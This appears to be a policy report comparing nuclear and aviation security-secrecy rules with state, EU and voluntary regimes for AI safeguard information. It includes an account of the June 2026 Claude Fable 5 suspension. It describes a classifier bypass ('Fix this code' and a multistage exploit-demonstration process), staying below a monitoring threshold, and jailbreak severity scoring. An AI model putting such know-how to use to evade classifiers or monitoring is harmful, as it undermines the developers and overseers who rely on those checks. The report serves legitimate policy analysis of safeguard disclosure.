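Nuclear reviews can also fail to show how well a plant is protected on an ordinary day. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, writes that mock attackers had beaten 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the results will become less reliable after 2028, when operators will run the exercises and the NRC will watch. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, disagrees. He told Nuclear News that operators know their plants better and will make the scenarios more realistic. That knowledge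 may well improve the scenarios, but it also lets operators steer them towards what their guards do well. An AI developer that chose when outsiders could test its classifiers could likewise steer the tests towards what the classifiers do well.

Reviewers can partly avoid outdated findings by testing things that change slowly. In April 2026 the NRC decided that its inspectors should assess a plant's security activities as a whole and focus less on lists of separate requirements. Critics see this mainly as a way to halve the inspection effort, and they may be right, but the approach suits AI better than it suits reactors. A classifier's score no longer applies once the classifier is replaced, but a reviewer can measure how long a company takes to notice and fix a jailbreak on any version, because that time reflects the company's staff and procedures.

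## Who could enforce a secrecy rule on global AI companies?

Private companies already keep security secrets under government rules. They own most US reactors, and airlines fly between countries. Being private and global therefore doesn't by itself set AI developers apart from the holders of nuclear and aviation secrets. AI developers differ because they need no licence, their work isn't tied to one place, and no expert regulator decides which of their details are dangerous.

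### Licences, places and regulators

A company cannot run a reactor without an NRC licence, and an airline cannot fly from a US airport without a security programme that TSA accepts. A regulator that can stop a company from operating rarely needs to threaten other penalties. No US law requires a licence to release an AI model. New York and Illinois will come closest from January 2027, when large developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in either state.

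Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The disclosure statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its share of the regulator's costs. Neither state's law lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is unsafe, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

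A reactor's guard plan concerns one site, and one country's police would respond to an attack there. An AI company may train a model in one place, run it on servers in several countries and employ safeguards staff on two continents. The same classifier protects people in Paris and Sacramento, so many governments have a legitimate reason to ask how it works. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and federal law could bind them about as easily as it binds American airlines. A secrecy rule would be harder to enforce against their foreign staff, foreign governments with their own claims to the information, and foreign competitors.

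The NRC and TSA write the criteria for marking documents, employ people who understand the threat and settle disputes, though they don't mark every document themselves. In AI, expertise and authority belong to different organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's testers know a great deal about how safeguards fail, but they cannot give companies orders. California sends AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and fires. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. New York will charge developers for the cost of running its office, and both states' offices could hire specialists. Until they do, they will struggle to judge whether a passage about a classifier would help an attacker.

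### How aviation and nuclear secrets cross borders

Countries solved part of this problem for aviation through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Annex 17 to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets minimum standards for aviation security and requires each state to protect aviation security information, including information it receives from other states. ICAO gives its detailed advice in a security manual available only to governments and others with a reason to use it.

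ICAO audits its members but cannot fine anyone. A state that departs from a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs. Individual countries can apply stronger pressure because they control access to their airports. A foreign airline that flies to the United States must follow a security programme that TSA has accepted. That programme is SSI, so the airline and the employees who handle it are covered persons, even at a headquarters abroad. TSA would have trouble collecting a fine from an employee in another country, but it has considerable influence over an airline that wants to keep flying to the United States.

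Nuclear security information mostly stays within the country that holds it. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes guidance on protecting it, but each state decides what is sensitive, who may see it and how to punish a leak. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, states must protect what other members tell them in confidence, and may withhold information whose release would endanger their own security. This works because hardly anyone abroad needs to read an American plant's guard plan.

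AI safeguards are closer to the aviation case, and sharing information about them is risky because each new holder may leak it. If each government that receives a secret leaks it once in 20 years on average, ten governments would together leak it once every two years. In the earlier model of how long a secret stays useful, leaks at that rate would remove most of the useful life of a secret about a guard-plan flaw, but only about two months from that of an unobservable monitoring threshold.

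Sharing a secret more widely adds little risk if the developer will soon replace it. The security case for keeping AI safeguard information within one country is therefore weaker than the case for keeping a guard plan there, as long as the governments that receive the information are careful and do not want to misuse it.

### What the American states require

California was the first state to regulate secrecy about AI safeguards, as part of a law that requires publication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

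The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions. The act gives no state office a right to read the retained text, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

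SB 53 allows redactions for both commercial and security reasons, as the definition of SSI does, but it requires companies to justify each one, so readers should be able to tell which reason applies. That would improve on Anthropic's sabotage reports, whose readers had to guess. The unexplained redactions in the company's February 2026 risk report would be hard to defend in a document published to comply with the act.

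Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, misleads the public about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or does not follow its own framework. Unlike the SGI rules, SB 53 has no penalty for publishing too much. A developer that blacked out half its framework might break the law, but an employee who posted the classifier's weak points online would not, though the company could sue under its contract or trade-secret law. The law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns developers against excessive redaction.

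SB 53 has a rule like the nuclear need-to-know rule, but it applies to the state's own staff. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The office must limit access to people with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Because developers write the summaries, these protections cover only the information they choose to include.

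The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have required developers to show state officials their unredacted safety protocols. It would also have required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). ZwillGen put the bill's maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

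The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January contains SB 53's redaction rule almost word for word and does not require developers to show anyone the full protocol. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. The new office may still write rules that require developers to send it their frameworks, so New York could recover some of what it gave up.

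A May 2026 bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would read the unredacted documents and report whether the redactions complied with the law. State officials could inspect the full report on request. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. Of the American state proposals discussed here, this is the closest to the nuclear and aviation systems, because someone outside the company would check what it had decided to hide.

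Illinois has already enacted a weaker version. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), its law is the first in the United States to require annual outside audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These conditions are stricter in some ways than the SSI rules, though the act doesn't require a background check.

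The developer then sends a redacted copy of the audit report to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. If they request access to the report, the developer may still apply its redactions. A private auditor whom the developer chose and paid may therefore know more about its safeguards than the officials who enforce the law. The act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

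The three state laws would be compatible with a federal secrecy rule. Each allows redactions that federal law requires, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress created a protected category for AI safeguards, developers could redact the protected details from their state filings without any change to the state laws.

### What Europe can demand

The European Union's AI Act applies to a model sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, and the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts the EU's greater reliance on disclosure to officials with California's SB 53, under which most disclosures go to the public.

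*Article 78* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. This duty is subject to exceptions in EU trade-secret law, which shields some disclosures made to expose wrongdoing. The accompanying *Recital 167*, published by the European Commission, adds national security and classified information to the interests that officials should protect.

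A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this balance favours companies. Regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. If the post is right, officials may hold information they could use in private but would struggle to discuss in public. The SGI rules put more of the burden on whoever wants secrecy, because information must meet a test of significant harm to be protected.

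The Act allows much larger fines than the American state laws do. The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The larger fine gives a company a stronger reason to answer the Commission's requests, but the Commission would still have to know what to ask for.

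Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to give the Commission's AI Office their safety reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most. This is much like the nuclear system, where the regulator also reads the full text and the company publishes less.

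### Sharing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, have no power to demand information about safeguards. They learn about safeguards through agreements with developers to test their models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given their testers details of its safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules. No law required this, but the company had something to gain from being open because the testers found weaknesses it could then repair.

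On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created another voluntary channel, a government review of new frontier models. The order also provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. If the clearinghouse handled weaknesses in AI safeguards as well as ordinary software flaws, it could let one developer warn its competitors privately. Anthropic had no such route when it found that its classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms.

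The next table compares these arrangements with the nuclear and aviation rules.

| Arrangement | Who decides what is secret | Who else may see it | Penalty | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGI | The holder, under NRC criteria | People with a need to know, most after a background check | Fines, and prison for wilful violations | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it |
| SSI | The holder, with TSA making the final decision | Covered persons with a need to know | Civil fines | Transport companies, including foreign airlines that fly to the US |
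| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody by right | Up to $1 million, for publishing too little | No territorial limit in the text; fines only for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody by right, unless the new office requires it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Illinois act | The developer | A private auditor from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Registration for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in Illinois |
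| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, subject to the Commission's requests | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Models on the EU market |
| CAISI and UK institute agreements | The developer | The institutes' testers, as far as the developer agrees | None in statute | Developers that take part |
| US order of June 2026 | The developer | Government reviewers, as far as the developer agrees | None for staying out | Developers that take part |

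### One threshold, three requests

Suppose a developer's monitoring system scores each account for suspicious activity and sends any account that scores above 70 to a human reviewer. Someone who knew that threshold could try to stay below it. Officials in California, at the European Commission and at the UK institute all want to know the threshold.

California's officials would probably never see a developer's monitoring threshold. SB 53 requires the developer to explain its general approach to reducing risk, which it can do without giving the number. If the number did appear in a document it had to publish, the developer could redact it on public-safety grounds, state that it had removed a monitoring threshold because users could exploit it, and keep the original for five years. Officials would see the same redacted version as the public. An employee responsible for catastrophic risks could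 tell the Attorney General if they had good reason to think the threshold created a serious danger, and the act forbids the company to prevent this.

The Commission could demand the exact threshold and fine the developer for refusing. If the developer called the number a trade secret, officials would have to protect it, but the developer would still have to give it to them. The developer might reasonably argue that the Commission needs to know only that a threshold exists and how well it works, since a threshold of 70 means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the system calculates the score.

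The UK institute could not require anything, but it might well learn the most. Its testers could use the threshold and an explanation of the score to try to evade the monitoring, then tell the developer how they did it. The institute is subject to Britain's freedom of information law, which has exemptions for information received in confidence.

In this example the organisation with the least legal power gets the most useful information, because it offers the developer something in return. That arrangement is also the easiest to end, so a developer with an embarrassing weakness could stop sharing when an outside opinion would be most valuable.

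A federal secrecy rule modelled on SGI would change little in California, where the developer could already redact the number. The UK institute would need an exemption, perhaps like the one that lets certain foreign representatives see SGI without fingerprinting. The Commission would be the hard case. The Code of Practice makes room for national security law, but the AI Act does not clearly excuse a company for withholding information that a foreign government forbids it to share. The developer could therefore face an American penalty for answering and a European fine for refusing. The two governments would have to settle this by agreement before the rule took effect, as aviation authorities do.

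### Foreign staff and foreign models

The FBI check normally required for SGI access mainly covers arrests and convictions in the United States, so it reveals little about an engineer who recently moved there from another country. AI companies' researchers, contractors and outside testers come from all over the world. An American regulator could ask foreign police for equivalent checks, but these would take time, and some governments are much less reliable than others.

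Limiting access to US citizens would be simpler, but it would exclude some of the people best able to find weaknesses. Xander Davies's team works for the British government, and Franco tested Anthropic's models from Italy. Neither needed secret company documents to find jailbreaks, though companies would probably learn more if such people could see them. Under US export-control law, which the government applied to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, telling a foreign national about controlled technology can already count as an export, even inside the United States.

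Companies currently rely on contracts. Anthropic's bug-bounty participants sign a non-disclosure agreement wherever they live, and a contract can apply in other countries without a treaty. But suing a freelance tester in a distant country over a leaked jailbreak would be slow, and the developer would have fixed the weakness before a court ruled. Contracts work best on people who want to be hired again.

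Foreign developers that release open-weight models are a harder problem, and aviation has no equivalent. An airline that never flies to the United States is outside TSA's rules, but it also cannot bring an attacker to a US airport. An American user can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, even if its developer has no US office.

SB 53 formally covers such releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. But its fines apply only to large developers, so a foreign company with $400 million in revenue could ignore the act without a penalty even if its model passed the computing threshold. California would also find it hard to collect a fine from a larger company with no assets in the United States.

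A secrecy rule would do little to protect these models' safeguards, because attackers can remove them without knowing how they work. A foreign developer could also publish research on classifiers similar to those an American company had to keep secret.

American developers might reasonably ask why they should protect details of their safeguards when a foreign model without safeguards gives the same dangerous answer. The state laws don't allow that excuse. They exclude information from catastrophic risk only if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of AI model that these laws cover. The rule makes sense as a way to stop developers from citing each other's failures, but it doesn't change what an attacker can download.

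### Can the companies keep a secret from a state?

A legal duty of secrecy achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can read the files. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that rates how well a company protects its model weights. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, explains that such protection can deter criminals and other non-state attackers but may fail against a sophisticated operation by a government such as China's.

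The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to the Daily Sabah. There is better evidence for the general point. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that neither fully met level 3. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or governments using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

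The scale concerns model weights, and safeguard documents may be easier to steal. Weights fill very large files that are difficult to move out of a company unnoticed. A list of unfixed jailbreaks could fit in an e-mail, and the people who fix them, test them and handle customer complaints may all need parts of it.

A state that stole the weights, on the other hand, would have no use for the list. The classifiers run alongside the model, so the thief could leave them out, and could retrain the model to stop refusing. Secrecy about safeguards therefore matters mainly against attackers who have to use the developer's service, such as criminals, small groups and individuals, who are roughly the attackers level 3 is meant to deter. Weak protection against states could still do harm, because a government might steal the list to pass to a proxy group, or to use the developer's newest model before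 anyone could steal it.

The NRC does not require a reactor operator to protect its plant against attack by an enemy of the United States, and leaves that job to the government. Rosen argued that AI companies likewise need government help, including classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do much more themselves and that the government should require them to. The two positions are compatible, but Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' work. These measures could also slow repairs to safeguards, because the staff who fix a jailbreak need to see it quickly.

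Encryption may also become less dependable. Gupta reports that US officials said the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read later, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. If adversaries read the material years later, they would do more damage with a guard plan, which might still be accurate in five years, than with a monitoring threshold that the developer changes every year.

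AI companies are hiring people who know how intelligence services work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Former officials can bring experience, but not their old agencies' current secrets. A category for AI that served the original purpose of SSI would let agencies share unclassified warnings with company staff who have no security clearance. Developers would then have a reason to accept the handling rules, because the government would be supplying some of the protected information as well as guarding it.

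## What did the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them, because the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past a safeguard. The government restricted who could use the models but did not make information about their safeguards secret, so the case only partly tests the comparison with nuclear plants and airports. It is still useful evidence on how outsiders find weaknesses, how fast a developer can repair them and how one country's order can affect users elsewhere.

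### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Its researchers found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject.

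That account of the call comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. An earlier Fortune (2026) article left open whether Amazon had been testing the model at the White House's request. Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials. A spokesperson told Reuters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, 2026). The Decoder reported that executives from other technology companies also took concerns to the administration.

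On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model. Bloomberg saw the letter and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

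Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whose access the order did not restrict. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to that model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

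Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. The government relied on knowing who that model's users were, which is how the nuclear and aviation rules work. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had to wait for a better classifier.

### How serious was the bypass?

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Anthropic reran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the freely downloadable Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's prompts had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution, and none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart.

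All of this is based on Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a large commercial interest in the results. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, a government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

The best outside witness is Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, which limits her independence, but most commentators had not seen the evidence. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Techzine also called the bypass minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier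 AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

The government said much less. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Press reports also mentioned fears of unauthorised Chinese access. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the public reporting suggested a more serious worry, that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks on them.

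If that worry was justified, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not answer it, because Amazon might have stopped well short of what its method could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing of the kind. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats. That view is much easier to explain if officials feared what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards than if they objected to the vulnerabilities Amazon found.

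The public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it came from Anthropic or from someone it had chosen. In the officials' defence, they had to decide within about a day of Jassy's call. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the general public without safeguards, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. But a ban on foreign nationals was a strange way to deal with a broken safeguard, because if Anthropic had been able to identify them, an American criminal could have kept using the model.

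### Finding the flaw and fixing it

Amazon's researchers found the bypass by using the model. None of the accounts mentions a leaked document, so restricting access to Anthropic's files would probably not have stopped them. The White House knew about the weakness two days after the launch, although Amazon may have had access to the model earlier.

It is less clear how much skill the technique took. Fortune (2026), drawing on a blog post by Moussouris, reduced it to three words, "Fix this code". But Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes Moussouris describing a multistage process in which the researchers generated test scripts that could be turned into a demonstration attack. Anybody could have typed the three words, but fewer people would have known what to do with the replies.

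The press had published those words by 15 June, before Anthropic had announced a repair. Under the nuclear rules, a report on an uncorrected defect would have been SGI. Publication did little damage because nobody could use Fable 5 that week. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can take it offline while repairing a weakness, so it has much less need to keep the weakness secret. A nuclear operator can shut down a reactor, but the fuel remains a target for sabotage.

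Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters too, because if 1% of independent attempts got useful answers, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 99% figure also covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworded version.

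FAR.AI independently tested the restored Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak, but it was looking for much broader attacks than Amazon's bypass. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

The controls ended eighteen days after the order, longer than the one to ten days Anthropic usually takes to adjust a classifier. The engineering may have taken much less time than the negotiations. Even if it took all eighteen days, it was far quicker than the 18 months nuclear plants needed to adapt to the revised threat of 2003.

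Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had got worse. They also reported blocked questions about basic biology, which a cybersecurity classifier should not affect, so some complaints may concern limits that had existed since launch.

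Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who triggers the classifier may get much the same answer. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, that is harmless, but the repair did little for security and mainly satisfied the government. If the officials were right, the classifier is more valuable because it would keep users away from abilities that only the newer model has.

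### An American order with worldwide effect

The suspension is strong evidence that a national government can exert control over global AI companies. After a single letter from the US government, customers on every continent lost access within hours. The order worked because Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose, and it had confidentially filed to go public only weeks before.

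The order's legal basis was much less certain than its effect. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers could find no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code or technology behind it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

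The NRC, by contrast, must justify its SGI orders to Congress. Anthropic initially said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A similar duty to explain might have forced officials to say which ability they feared, which was the main point in dispute.

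The order also shut out people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher on technology and security at the University of California, told Reuters that it stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. The second letter removed that obstacle for Mythos 5 after two weeks. A secrecy rule that limited access by nationality would also shut out some of the engineers who repair classifiers, and a two-week gap in their work could be longer than the repair itself.

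Kimi K2.7 stayed available during the suspension because an order to Anthropic could not restrict it. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have used it then to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

Other American developers noticed the suspension. On 26 June OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and delayed their general release. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". That overstates the law, since the order named one company and lasted 18 days, but it may be about right as a description of how a cautious company would now behave.

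Anthropic responded by promising to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for independent testing. These promises are voluntary, but they give some government staff regular access to information about AI safeguards, which the staff would have to keep secret under whatever rules already apply to them.

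### What the classifiers should block

After the suspension, Anthropic told the public more about its safeguards. In July it published a four-category list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
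| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction for safety |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Uses are prohibited if they offer attackers far more than defenders, a test close to the question Swire asked about disclosure. These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or a few other topics, although other classifiers cover some of them.

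The list also helps to explain why the bypass worked. Under it, fixing simple flaws in code is a benign use, while finding flaws is low-risk or high-risk depending on whether other models could find them too. A programmer who wants a repair and an attacker who wants to know what is broken can submit the same code with the same three words, so a classifier that sees only the request has little basis for distinguishing them.

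Anthropic published the list of categories without the thresholds. An attacker can learn from the list which kinds of request to imitate, but honest customers need it to plan their work, as air passengers need the rules on liquids. The June order did not prevent Anthropic from publishing it, but a broad secrecy rule might have.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting its severity scale, which has four criteria:

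- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Raters add the four scores to get the level, from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may raise the result, for example if several weaknesses are more dangerous in combination, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, raters stop and assign level 0.

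In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets a minimum and maximum for the result. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

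The table applies the Forum's scale to Amazon's bypass. The scores are illustrative judgements. Only the capability gain differs between the last two columns.

| Criterion | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | If Anthropic was right | If officials' worst fear was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | As capable as the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
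| Capability scope | One action or target | Unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Experts must steer it | A novice can automate it | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 5, but the gain of 0 keeps the rating at the bottom | 8 out of 12 |

A shared scale would not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides would still have disagreed about the first row, but they would have known what to test. A neutral body with Amazon's prompts, Fable 5 without its safeguards and a few competing models could probably have measured the capability gain in days. So far, both scales have been written by the companies whose products would be rated, so a government may want its own testers to do the scoring.

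Discoverability is the closest equivalent in either scale to the NRC's exclusion of features that the public can easily discern. Anthropic's draft gives the top score to a technique that is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gives zero to one that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Before the press printed "Fix this code", the technique qualified for both scores, because it was very easy to find and Amazon had, as far as the public knew, kept it confidential.

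A rater who gave it zero would be treating Amazon's silence as protection, although another tester could have typed the same words that afternoon. The Forum's version avoids this problem, at least as Tom's Hardware describes it, because a low score depends on how much money or special access it takes to find the technique. A jailbreak that takes little money or access to find would still be rated dangerous, even if its finder said nothing.

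## Could a secrecy rule bind people who find a weakness themselves?

Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass to Anthropic, and there is no sign that they planned to publish it. A secrecy rule that bound only Anthropic would have left them free to publish. A rule that bound everyone who finds a weakness would have prohibited that, but it would also have made it illegal for people to describe what they had seen a commercial product do. American law already treats people who work out a secret for themselves in three different ways, depending on whether the secret concerns airports, nuclear plants or nuclear weapons.

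### Airports: a list of people

The aviation rules bind people because of their role. The researchers who bought an airport body scanner on eBay and got weapons past it were not airport staff, airlines or government contractors, so the rules would probably not have covered them. A gap that a passenger notices at a checkpoint also seems to fall outside the definition of SSI, because the passenger did not learn of it "in the conduct of security activities".

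Two entries in TSA's list of covered persons could still apply to an outsider. One covers researchers on government-backed security work. The other covers anyone who has prepared a vulnerability assessment that will go to the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation in support of a federal security programme. TSA probably had consultants in mind. But on a strict reading, a researcher who writes up a flaw for the government may have to keep it secret, even though they could have discussed it freely if they had posted it online instead.

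An AI rule that followed this pattern would bind developers, their contractors and perhaps government testers, but not an independent researcher such as Franco.

### Nuclear plants: three verbs

The SGI rules bind any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Proposed Generic Communications; Protection of Safeguards Information* (2009), the earlier regulation covered only certain licensees, such as reactor operators, and people who dealt with SGI through a relationship with those licensees. The NRC removed that limit in a rule that took effect in February 2009.

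"Receives" and "acquires" clearly cover a reporter who gets hold of a leaked guard plan. "Produces" is harder to interpret. A consultant who writes a guard plan produces SGI, but it is much less clear whether a person who watches a plant from a public road for a month and notes when the patrols pass also produces it.

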